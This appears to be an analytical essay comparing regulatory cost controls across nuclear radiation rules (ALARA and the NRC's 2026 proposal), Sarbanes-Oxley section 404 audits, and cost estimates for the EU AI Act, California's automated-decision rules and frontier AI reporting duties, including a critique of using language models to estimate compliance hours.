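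No law defines "grossly disproportionate". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the British regulator suggested that a measure to protect workers could cost up to about three times its benefit before the cost became grossly disproportionate. For measures to protect the public, the multiple ranged from two for low risks to ten for high ones.

Suppose 20 maintenance workers each receive 0.5 rem a year, or 100 person-rem in total over ten years. The plant can buy up to three layers of shielding at $200,000 each, and each layer halves the remaining dose. The table leaves out inflation and discounting, and uses the American price for both tests.

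| Layer | Person-rem avoided | Benefit at $5,200 | Cost | American price test | British test, with a multiple of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | $260,000 | $200,000 | Buy | Buy |
| Second | 25 | $130,000 | $200,000 | May refuse | Buy, since the ceiling is $390,000 |
| Third | 12.5 | $65,000 | $200,000 | May refuse | May refuse, since the ceiling is $195,000 |

The plant spends $200,000 under the American test and $400,000 under the British one. Without any price, an inspector could ask for the third layer, and then a fourth, even though the third prevents about 0.007 expected deaths, compared with about 0.03 for the first layer at the same cost.

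Both tests work as stopping rules because each layer achieves less than the one before, but they don't cap the total cost. A plant with a thousand cheap ways to reduce exposure might have to pay for all of them. A higher price also moves the stopping point. At the 1995 figure of $2,000, the first layer would have been worth only $100,000, and the plant could have refused even that one.

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put a dollar value on avoiding radiation exposure, yet plants still spent more than that value required. The NRC used the figure in its own analyses, but the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) didn't guarantee that a plant could stop there. A dollar value limits costs only if firms can rely on it when an inspector disagrees.

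### The 2025 order and the 2026 rule

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider "determinate radiation limits," meaning fixed numbers. The same order set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA, according to the American Institute of Physics.

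The NRC's new rule, proposed in July 2026, would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the 5 rem and 0.1 rem limits. The agency also kept the linear model because it found no accepted alternative. It rejected a simple pass-or-fail limit because the evidence suggests that any safe threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem limit for workers.

The proposal would replace ALARA with what the NRC calls a graded approach, in which particular doses trigger particular duties. For example, plants would have to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5. As long as doses stay within the limits, guidance would let a plant refuse any further measure that costs more than the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem avoided. That would give plants the kind of stopping rule that ALARA lacked. Plants also wouldn't have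 to analyze doses to the public below 0.025 rem a year.

Other parts of the proposal loosen the requirements themselves. Some workers could exceed the annual dose limit if they stayed within a multi-year limit. The standard for radioactive emissions would rise from 0.010 to 0.025 rem a year. By the NRC's figures, someone who received 0.025 rem a year for 70 years would have about a 1 in 1,150 chance of a fatal cancer from it, compared with 1 in 2,900 under the current standard. The ordinary chance of dying from cancer is about 1 in 5, and few people, if any, would receive the full dose for that long.

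Supporters of dropping ALARA mostly want certainty. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to adding a rule that motorists must drive as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, thought ALARA was a fair idea but said that in practice it had forced companies to adopt increasingly strict measures. Nieh expects the change to help designers of new, smaller reactors most.

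Some supporters also want to raise the limit on public radiation exposure. In 2025, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory recommended raising it to 0.5 rem a year, Reason reported. They argued that studies had generally not shown significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. The NRC kept the linear model because a study can fail to detect a small but real risk, especially when so many people get cancer from other causes.

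Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that the change would give companies less reason to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that loosening the rules without new evidence wouldn't speed up nuclear development and could do harm, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026).

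The NRC's own estimate of the savings gives Huff some support. The agency expects the whole rule to save about $9.5 million a year across all licensees, including reactors and hospitals. A pair of reactors in Georgia had an estimated price of $25 billion by 2020. The savings estimate leaves out some benefits that the agency couldn't quantify, and faster approval of new designs could be worth far more. Still, if ALARA were the main reason reactors are expensive, removing it should save much more than the NRC expects.

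The industry's trade association says plants will keep reducing doses anyway, which would protect workers but limit the savings. The rule could take effect in early 2027.

### Applying this to AI

The NRC's price works because the agency can estimate how many deaths a safety measure prevents. A worker's badge records the dose, scientists estimate the cancer risk per rem, and economists estimate what people will pay to avoid that risk. Each estimate is uncertain, but everyone uses the same units. AI developers have no agreed unit of catastrophic risk, and nobody can measure how much a new safeguard reduces it.

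Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million people, and regulators value each life at $9 million, as the NRC does. A round of tests is then worth $9 million if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and $900 million if it lowers the chance by one in ten thousand. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so a price per life would put almost no limit on what a developer might have to spend.

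Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison to AI risks than everyday radiation is, because regulators can't measure them in advance either. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate how often a reactor might release radiation. In 1985, analysts used this method to evaluate 80 possible safety improvements to one reactor design, valuing each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided at $1,000. Federal law caps what operators owe after an accident, so fear of lawsuits alone may not lead them to spend enough on safety.

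AI developers could try something similar, but they lack comparable records of failure. A valve behaves much the same way in thousands of plants, while each new model may have abilities that earlier ones didn't. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task or breaks into a test network, but they can't yet turn the results into an agreed probability of disaster.

The backfit rule would be easier to copy, because a regulator can apply it without an exact number. An AI law could require the regulator, before imposing a new test on models already released, to explain why the test would substantially improve safety and why the improvement justifies the cost. The regulator would sometimes have to rely on judgment, and courts might disagree about what counts as substantial. The burden of proof could also block precautions against a threat nobody has seen before, so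 the law would probably need an emergency exception like the NRC's.

Nuclear construction also shows the value of settling requirements before expensive work begins. A law could fix most of the tests for a model when its training starts and apply tests added later only to the next model. This would reduce safety less in AI than in nuclear power if developers replace their models every few months, since a reactor may run for 60 years. But if a model had an unexpected and dangerous ability, the fixed list might not include a test for it.

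## Sarbanes-Oxley and the price of mandatory audits

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 made public companies buy a new kind of outside audit and set no limit on its price. The government expected compliance to cost an average company $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee, but large companies reported spending millions in the first year. Costs then fell, partly because companies got better at the work and partly because regulators required less of it.

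### What the law requires

Section 404 concerns internal controls, the routine checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring two managers to approve any large payment. Under section 404(a), managers must assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. They can't call the controls effective if they find one material weakness, a flaw that could let a serious error into the accounts.

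Under section 404(b), the company must also pay an independent auditor to test the controls and give an opinion on them, called an attestation. To test the payment rule, an auditor might pick 25 payments and look for both signatures. The auditor's fee depends on how many controls are tested and how thoroughly, and the act doesn't specify either. Congress left both to a new nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and penalizes bad work.

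### The official estimate and the reported costs

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had to estimate the cost of its own rule for carrying out section 404. One critic called its first estimate "completely incorrect," according to the magazine CFO, and the agency recalculated. In the final rule, the SEC (2003) estimated the cost at $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. The per-company cost included $55,647 for 278 hours of staff time and $35,286 for outside help.

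The estimate left out the auditor's fee, the one cost that an outsider would control, although many companies had warned that it could be substantial. The SEC explained that the act required the attestation and that the PCAOB would set the standard for it. The SEC also assumed that the work would shrink by 75 percent after the first year. If $91,000 was an average over three years, the first year should have cost about $182,000.

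Two surveys covered the first year, 2004. Financial Executives International, a professional association, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. Accounting Today reported that they had spent an average of $4.36 million, 39 percent more than companies had estimated earlier. Charles River Associates' *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Costs and Remediation of Deficiencies* (2005) gives a higher average of $7.8 million for 90 companies in the Fortune 1000. The four largest accounting firms commissioned that study and supplied the figures from their own clients' accounts.

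Finance executives wanted lighter rules and auditors earned money from the existing ones, so both groups had an interest in the debate. The best later evidence comes from the SEC (2009), which received 3,138 responses to a survey about costs before and after it loosened the rules in 2007.

| Figures | Auditor's attestation fee | Staff time | Other costs | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official estimate, 2003 | Left out | $56,000 | $35,000 | $91,000 |
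| Finance executives' survey, 2004 | $1.30m | $1.34m | $1.72m | $4.36m |
| Accounting firms' figures, 2004 | $1.9m | $5.9m, including other costs | | $7.8m |
| SEC survey, last year before the 2007 changes | $0.82m | $1.53m | $0.60m | $2.87m |
| SEC survey, first year after them | $0.65m | $1.35m | $0.45m | $2.33m |

The parts in the SEC survey don't add up exactly to the totals because some companies didn't answer every question. The survey rows cover only companies that had an auditor's attestation.

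Excluding the auditor's fee, the average cost finance executives reported for 2004 was still more than 30 times the SEC's estimate. But the comparison is unfair, because the estimate covered thousands of small companies and the survey covered mostly large ones. Staff hours show more clearly where the estimate was wrong. Among companies that needed only the managers' assessment, which were mostly small, the median was 500 hours in the first year after the 2007 changes, less than twice the SEC's 278. Among companies that also needed an attestation, the median was 3,600. Company size explains some of that gap, but auditors' demands for evidence probably explain some of it too.

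### Why costs were so high at first

The SEC's rule didn't require particular controls, and the agency expected this flexibility to keep costs low. But companies also had to satisfy an auditor, so many looked to the auditor's standard for guidance. In 2006, the SEC acknowledged that companies were largely basing their own assessments on that standard. Even the accounting firms weren't sure what it required. They told the SEC that uncertainty about "how much is enough" had contributed to first-year costs, according to Accounting Today.

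The standard also set a low bar for what counted as a problem. A flaw was a "significant deficiency" if it created more than a remote chance of an error that was more than inconsequential. Charles River Associates found that the average company fixed 271 deficiencies during the year and had about 77 left at the end. Almost 96 percent of those left were too minor to count as significant deficiencies, and only five material weaknesses remained across all 90 companies. Nobody had to grade the deficiencies that companies had already fixed, so some of those may have been serious.

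Auditors also had strong reasons to avoid blame. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had just collapsed, and the PCAOB could now inspect and punish the remaining firms. Extra testing earned them extra fees as well. The surveys didn't measure how much these incentives mattered, but the companies' complaints are consistent with them. In the finance executives' survey, 71 percent wanted audits to concentrate more on risk and 66 percent wanted less documentation.

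Competition was also weak. Only four accounting firms were large enough to audit most big companies. The SEC required the attestation to come from the firm that already audited the company's accounts, so a company couldn't take bids for the new work without replacing its auditor.

A shortage of auditors can't explain most of the cost, though, because audit fees made up only 24 to 30 percent of the first-year total. Even if the accounting firms had worked for free, their large clients would still have spent $5.9 million each. A cap on attestation fees would not have reduced most of the cost, and might not have reduced the staff hours that companies spent preparing for the auditor.

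Much of the first year's work was also unusual, because companies had to document their controls, often for the first time, and fix the bad ones. Some of these fixes were overdue, since an earlier law already required companies to maintain adequate controls. The SEC's economists called it debatable whether such fixes count as a cost of section 404.

Costs dropped once this work was done. The average in the finance executives' survey fell by 16.3 percent to $3.8 million in the second year, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *Compliance Costs Fall, Study Finds* (2006) reported a larger drop for the accounting firms' large clients, whose average fell by 44 percent to $4.8 million. The consultants who did that study gave learning as the main reason.

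### The 2007 auditing standard

In 2007, the PCAOB replaced its standard with a shorter list of procedures and told auditors to concentrate on the controls that mattered most. Auditors could do less testing at smaller companies and rely more on tests the company had already run. The SEC gave managers similar guidance to focus on controls that could prevent a material error. A large company could then spend little time on petty cash, for example, because the theft of all of it would hardly change the accounts.

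The new standard reduced the number of tasks and the hours spent on each, but it didn't set a maximum for either. Auditors still had to judge which risks were material.

In the SEC's survey, the average total cost fell by 19 percent after the new standard took effect, and the part of the audit fee that companies attributed to section 404 fell by 21 percent. The new standard may not explain the whole drop, because companies also had another year of practice. Companies also had to guess how much of their audit bill was for the attestation, since auditors usually don't list it separately. The whole audit bill fell by only 7 percent, which could be due to chance.

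Companies facing an attestation for the first time provide a better test, since they had no earlier attestations to learn from. According to research by Kinney and Shepardson (2009), cited by the SEC, these companies' audit fees rose by an average of 114 percent in 2004, 100 percent in 2005 and 91 percent in 2006, all under the old standard. In 2007, under the new one, the average increase was 54 percent. The increase was already shrinking as auditors gained experience, but it shrank much faster when the standard changed.

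Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008) reports that attestation fees fell by 5.4 percent in 2007 while auditors' hourly rates rose by about 5 percent. Those figures imply that auditors worked roughly 10 percent fewer hours on attestations, and that higher rates offset about half of what companies would otherwise have saved.

There is less evidence about how the lighter standard affected the quality of financial reports. SEC staff interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of the reports, and most said the benefits of section 404 hadn't changed much over time. That is reassuring, but it is based on a small number of opinions and doesn't measure errors in the reports.

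Attestations also miss many problems. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, cites a study which found that auditors had initially approved the controls at 66 percent of companies that later had to correct their accounts. The study didn't compare the two standards, so it can't show whether the lighter one led auditors to miss more problems.

### Exempting small companies

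Section 404 was hardest on small companies because much of the work costs about the same whatever a company's size. In 2006, GAO found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion, Fox News reported.

The SEC originally told small companies to comply from 2005, then postponed the attestation several times to give them time to prepare. In July 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands from the attestation.

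Some members of Congress wanted to exempt larger companies too. SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in public shares and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011). In 2012 Congress nevertheless exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue.

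The exemption saves companies less than it once did. GAO found that audit fees at 98 companies that lost it between 2019 and 2023 rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. An earlier study of companies that became subject to the attestation between 2004 and 2007 found an increase of more than 50 percent. GAO's sample doesn't represent all companies, and the 13 percent figure is a little low because some companies in the sample had begun paying for extra checks a year early.

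The effect of the exemption on accuracy is harder to determine. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show the share of companies that had to correct a material error in an average year:

| Type of company | Attestation required? | Share correcting a material error |
|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 2.5% |
| Medium | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed, with a temporary exemption | No | 4.0% |

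Small exempt companies did about as well as medium-sized ones with audited controls, which suggests that the exemption did little harm. Newly listed companies did worse, but young companies may make more mistakes with or without an auditor. Exempt companies accounted for 62 percent of all corrections in 2023. None of these figures isolates the effect of the auditor's attestation, because exempt companies differ from other companies in many ways.

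In 2026, the SEC proposed a much wider exemption, under which only companies with at least $2 billion of public shares would need an attestation (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). The agency estimated that this would exempt 80.8 percent of companies, which together account for only 6.5 percent of the value of public shares (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). Companies would also get at least a year's notice before their status changed (Cleary, 2026).

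Ann Wagner, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on capital markets, has called the attestation a "duplicative audit." David Scott, a Democrat on the subcommittee, argues that weakening the act would reduce investors' confidence, especially in smaller companies, according to PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act’s Impact on Capital Markets*.

The proposal would exempt most companies from the rule while still covering most investors' money. A threshold can do this because the amount investors could lose depends on the company's size, but the harm an AI developer could cause may not depend on the developer's size.

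### Whether costs would have kept growing

The early decline in costs is evidence against open-ended cost growth, especially because much of the decline came before the 2007 standard. Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2007) reports that average costs fell by 35 percent between the first and third years, under the old standard. The exact figure is unreliable because the companies surveyed varied from year to year, but the SEC's survey also found that costs tended to fall as companies gained experience.

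The auditor's fee was slower to fall. It dropped by 13 percent in the second year but by less than 1 percent in the third, even though companies cut their own staff hours by 10 percent that year. Working faster saves a company money but may leave an auditor with fewer hours to bill. Attestation fees fell sharply only after regulators reduced the required work.

Still, fees stayed flat rather than growing. Under the old standard, costs jumped to a high level and then started to fall. Three years is too short to rule out later growth, and regulators changed the standard before it was clear where costs would settle.

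More recent evidence is mixed. GAO found no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023 at the 98 companies it studied. Surveys by Protiviti, a consulting firm, found that companies' internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, which the firm attributed to outsourcing and offshoring.

Auditors and finance executives told GAO that attestation costs had risen, partly because PCAOB inspectors were finding more minor faults and demanding more documentation. A board member at one company said its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, much faster than the company grew.

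PCAOB officials replied that the standard hadn't changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections had been consistent. The broader figures deserve more weight than one company's experience, although they cover fewer years and may not be typical either. If the board member is right about the cause, a limit on scope can weaken even if its wording stays the same.

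## Cost estimates for the EU AI Act and California's automated-decision rules

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured what they cost, so the debate relies on forecasts. For the EU AI Act, the forecasts range from about €1 billion to €31 billion over the same five years, though they all start from the same estimate of the cost per AI system. Nearly all of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many systems the law would cover.

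### The price of one high-risk system

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets into a school. Before proposing the law in 2021, the European Commission hired researchers to estimate what these duties would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed that a typical system costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the activities each requirement involves, estimated the time for each from standard German government tables, and priced that time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

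| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Checking the training data | €2,763 |
| Keeping documents and records | €4,390 |
| Giving users information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Testing accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2 percent of the development cost, the source of the 17 percent figure that critics of the Act often quote. The total leaves out lawyers' and consultants' fees and the income a company loses while waiting to enter the market.

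The estimate depends heavily on the wage. At a workshop the researchers held, most experts said €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling all staff costs would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31 percent of the development cost.

But companies would do some of this work without a law, because customers want software that works. Renda and colleagues assumed that technology companies already did half of it and that other industries would gradually catch up. On that assumption, the additional cost would fall to €18,629 per system by 2025, or 11 percent. Their assumption was an informed guess based on how much data each industry used, since they had no records of companies doing the work.

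The Commission's own estimate was lower still, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The Commission left out accuracy testing, which it considered a normal part of making a product, and human oversight, which it treated as a cost to the system's users. The other three requirements add up to €10,780, and the Commission subtracted about a third for work that companies would do anyway. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost at up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI.

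Some products also need an outside assessor, called a notified body, to certify them. Renda and colleagues estimated that certification would cost €16,800 to €23,000 per system. Most of that would pay for about 50 hours of the assessor's time at €300 to €400 an hour. One expert warned that a complex system could easily take two or three times as long.

Those prices depend on enough assessors being willing to do the work. Notified bodies told the researchers that they rarely tested software, partly because they feared the legal consequences of missing a dangerous defect. The researchers expected a shortage of assessors to raise prices in the first few years, and costs to fall later with practice.

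### How the same study produced €31 billion

In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, published a much larger figure. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also predicted that the law would reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Adding up the yearly projections in the Commission's study reproduces the €31 billion and shows which assumptions matter:

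| Assumptions | Cost in 2025 | Total for 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI system in the EU pays the full 17 percent | €11.4bn | €31.3bn |
| Every system pays, but only for work companies wouldn't do anyway | €7.3bn | €24.2bn |
| As above, but only the 10 percent of systems that are high-risk pay | €0.73bn | €2.4bn |
| As above, with slower growth in AI spending | €0.35bn | €1.0bn |

Counting only high-risk systems cuts the estimated total by 90%, while excluding work that companies would do anyway cuts it by less than a quarter. If every high-risk system needed outside certification, that would add about €2 billion to the €2.4 billion estimate.

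CEPS, the think tank that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion figure was a gross exaggeration, because the main duties apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS was defending its own work for the Commission, but it was clearly right on this point.

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary and that industries making up as much as 35 percent of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. But applying the full 17 percent cost to 35 percent of AI systems gives about €11 billion over five years, not €31 billion. The 35 percent figure is probably too high, because the law covers particular uses rather than whole industries. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides admissions, but not software that plans timetables.

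The 10 percent figure is also a guess. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the real share, and the Commission used a range of 5 to 15 percent. Mueller also pointed out that regulators can add uses to the high-risk list, so the share could rise over time. That is a better argument than the €31 billion estimate because it is about a part of the law that could make costs grow.

Mueller also argued that if companies were already making their systems accurate and robust, the law was unnecessary. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights shouldn't depend on companies' good will. A law can cost most companies little and still be useful if it mainly forces the careless ones to do what the others already do.

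Total spending on AI is just as uncertain. Renda and colleagues forecast that the EU would invest between €13 billion and €32 billion in AI in 2023. The OECD later estimated that year's investment at about €257 billion. Most of the difference may come from definitions, since the OECD counted spending on skills, data and equipment. But multiplying the OECD's figure by 17 percent would give a cost of €44 billion in a single year, without any change in what the law requires.

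The high estimates are still cited, even though they have been disputed. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* for automating compliance, partly because compliance could account for up to 17 percent of a system's cost. They don't mention that this estimate assumes a company that isn't already doing any of the required work.

### Small companies and the €400,000 figure

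Mueller also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Most of this would go on a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to design and check its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and get its first product approved, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The €400,000 is roughly the sum of the €330,000 and one year of maintenance.

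These figures came from an expert on medical software at Philips and described a company with 100 employees. Mueller applied them to a business with €10 million in yearly revenue and calculated that the costs would equal about 40 percent of its profits. But most of the cost is for setting up the system, so by the same calculation the costs in later years would equal about 7 percent of profits.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said it would be misleading to count the cost of quality management systems, because most companies making AI systems already had them. The Commission overstated the point when it told Tech Monitor that these companies would have no additional costs. Its own study estimated that upgrading an existing quality system and getting one product approved would cost €118,000 to €175,000. But much of that was for outside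 audits, and the Commission's proposal let most providers of high-risk systems do the checks themselves.

Small companies would still be at a disadvantage. In the study's model, a company with 50 employees pays about 80 percent as much as one with 100, because much of the cost is fixed. Some small companies told the researchers that they might avoid high-risk products. That would reduce the total compliance cost, but the companies' customers would lose products that might have been useful.

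The UK government made a similar criticism of the study in its review of the evidence. Adding up compliance costs leaves out higher prices for customers, the uncertainty a new law creates, and any increase in public trust.

### Newer figures, and the largest developers

More recent estimates come mostly from industry. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a figure of €3.3 billion a year for complying with the AI Act, from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. That equals the study's highest forecast for high-risk systems worldwide in 2025, so it may be an old forecast rather than a new measurement.

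DIGITALEUROPE's members also said that their overall compliance costs had risen by 13 percent in six years. That figure covers all regulations and works out at about 2 percent a year, the European Central Bank's inflation target, so it isn't evidence that costs are rising out of control.

None of these figures is much use for estimating what the Act costs developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google. EU lawmakers added the duties for these models after the Commission's 2021 proposal. The study's typical system cost €170,000, while training a frontier model could already cost $100 million in 2023. Seventeen percent of that would be $17 million, whereas the study's fixed list of tasks would cost about $30,000. Neither is a sensible estimate, because the cost depends mostly on how many dangerous abilities a developer must test for and how thoroughly.

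Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower duty for frontier developers. Companies with very large models or computing clusters would send the government a report every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, Rinehart (2025) notes that three industry groups called this estimate far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even that would be small for a company that spends billions on research, but it covers only reporting, not safety testing or delay.

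### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act called the digital omnibus. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, gave its final approval on June 29, 2026 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The largest change delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products such as elevators and toys.

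The stand-alone systems got an extra 16 months. The higher forecast in the Commission's study was €726 million a year for all high-risk systems in 2025, so at that rate the delay would postpone a little under €1 billion of spending.

The extra time may also make compliance cheaper. The EU wanted technical standards to be ready before enforcement began. Without them, companies would have to guess how much testing was enough, as American companies did in the first year of section 404. Renda and colleagues had called it almost futile to estimate the cost of preparing for the Act before anyone had defined the standards.

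Several other changes reduce the number of systems or the amount of work:

- The Act used to give small companies lighter treatment, and the omnibus extended this to somewhat larger ones. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* described the limits as 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. The benefits include shorter documentation and easier access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.
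- Makers of machinery that contains AI have to follow only the safety rules for machinery, so they don't have to do the same work twice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that a feature which merely assists users or improves performance no longer counts as high-risk automatically, as long as its failure wouldn't endanger anyone.
- Companies must still train their staff to understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

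The Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register a system they have judged not to be high-risk, even though it belongs to a category on the high-risk list. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that lawmakers kept the duty and only shortened the form. Registration costs little, and it lets regulators find companies that have wrongly exempted themselves.

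The omnibus also added obligations. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Developers of general image generators may need safeguards to prevent such images.

In 2021, the Commission argued against exempting small suppliers of high-risk systems because a small software company can affect millions of people. The omnibus reduces their paperwork but keeps their main safety duties, which seems a reasonable compromise. It doesn't limit testing hours or assessors' fees.

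### California's estimate

California's privacy agency has also forecast the cost of rules on automated decisions. Under the rules, businesses that use personal data in risky ways must assess the risks and stop if they outweigh the benefits. Businesses must also tell people when a machine is used to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to offer them a loan or a job, and let them opt out in some cases.

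Economists working for the state estimated that the original proposal would cost about $3.4 billion in its first year, according to Rinehart. Cybersecurity audits, which were part of the same package, accounted for about $2 billion, the automated-decision rules for $835 million, and the risk assessments for $207 million. Most of the rest came from other updates to the state's privacy rules.

For a risk assessment, the economists allowed 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to do one, so they calculated three versions:

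| Share of businesses covered | Number of businesses | Cost per business | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $6,768 | $89m |
| 50% | 26,163 | $6,768 | $177m |
| 100% | 52,326 | $6,768 | $354m |

The official estimate of $207 million is the average of the three totals. Rinehart objected to the averaging because the economists could have chosen a best guess and given a range around it. A business that hired a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 instead of $6,768.

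In 2025, the agency narrowed its definition of automated decisions before adopting the final rules. In a calculation like this one, a narrower definition lowers the total by covering fewer businesses, and those still covered do the same 120 hours of work. Reducing the hours would save less within the range the economists considered. They assumed 240 to 360 hours per business for the automated-decision rules, so moving from the top of that range to the bottom would cut the total by a third, while covering a quarter of businesses instead of all of them would cut it by three-quarters.

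### Asking language models for an estimate

Rinehart suspected that official estimates were too low. To test this, Rinehart prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to each play a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate how many hours the company would need to comply.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
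| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Reports to the Commerce Department, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart took these results as a sign that governments systematically underestimate the cost of AI rules. But ChatGPT's range for the first risk assessment includes the official figure, and its range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one.

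The exercise can't measure the cost, because the models had no observations of companies doing the work. They generated plausible numbers from the text of the rules, perhaps influenced by other published estimates. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence, since they were trained on much of the same text and could share the same mistakes. To find the real cost, somebody would need to record the hours a sample of companies spent on the work.

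The models are still useful for showing which assumptions to recheck. California's economists assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first. The models' estimate for risk assessments is roughly 40 to 60 percent. This higher range seems believable, because the American government made an assumption similar to California's about section 404, and it proved too optimistic. But official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, in which Congress's audit office found one as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

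Rinehart's ten-year totals are much less reliable than the hours. The article puts the official cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But the first year costs $207 million and each of the next nine costs $31 million to $62 million, which adds up to $486 million to $765 million. The published total is about ten times too high, and so are the totals based on the models' hours.

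*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the same method to AB 1018, a broader California bill on automated decisions, and seems to contain the same error. Its highest first-year cost for a developer is $132,000, but its highest ten-year total is $8.3 million. A developer that paid twice the first-year amount every year would spend only $2.6 million over ten years.

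The models also gave different answers about who would have to comply with AB 1018. Gemini listed 19 types of business, Grok 30, ChatGPT 65 and Claude 92. Rinehart combined these lists with state business statistics and got total costs as high as trillions of dollars, but warned that these totals were sure to be too high.

Rinehart also used AI models to estimate the work of complying with New York's RAISE Act, which applies to frontier developers. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $560,000. The range is wide partly because the law's general wording leaves unclear how much work it requires, which would also make it hard for a developer's lawyers to estimate.

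### Growth or a higher starting point

Of the forecasts here, only the EU study's shows a clear upward trend. Its higher estimate for high-risk systems rises from €345 million in 2022 to €726 million in 2025. But the cost per system falls by 29 percent over the same period, and the total doubles only because the researchers expected European investment in AI to triple. A society that uses three times as much AI will probably spend more on checking it.

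In California, the official economists' and the language models' estimates both showed the yearly cost falling after the first year. For AB 1018, Claude's estimate for developers almost doubled in 2030 because the bill would require outside audits from then on. When a bill sets out such a requirement in advance, legislators can foresee the increase and vote against it.

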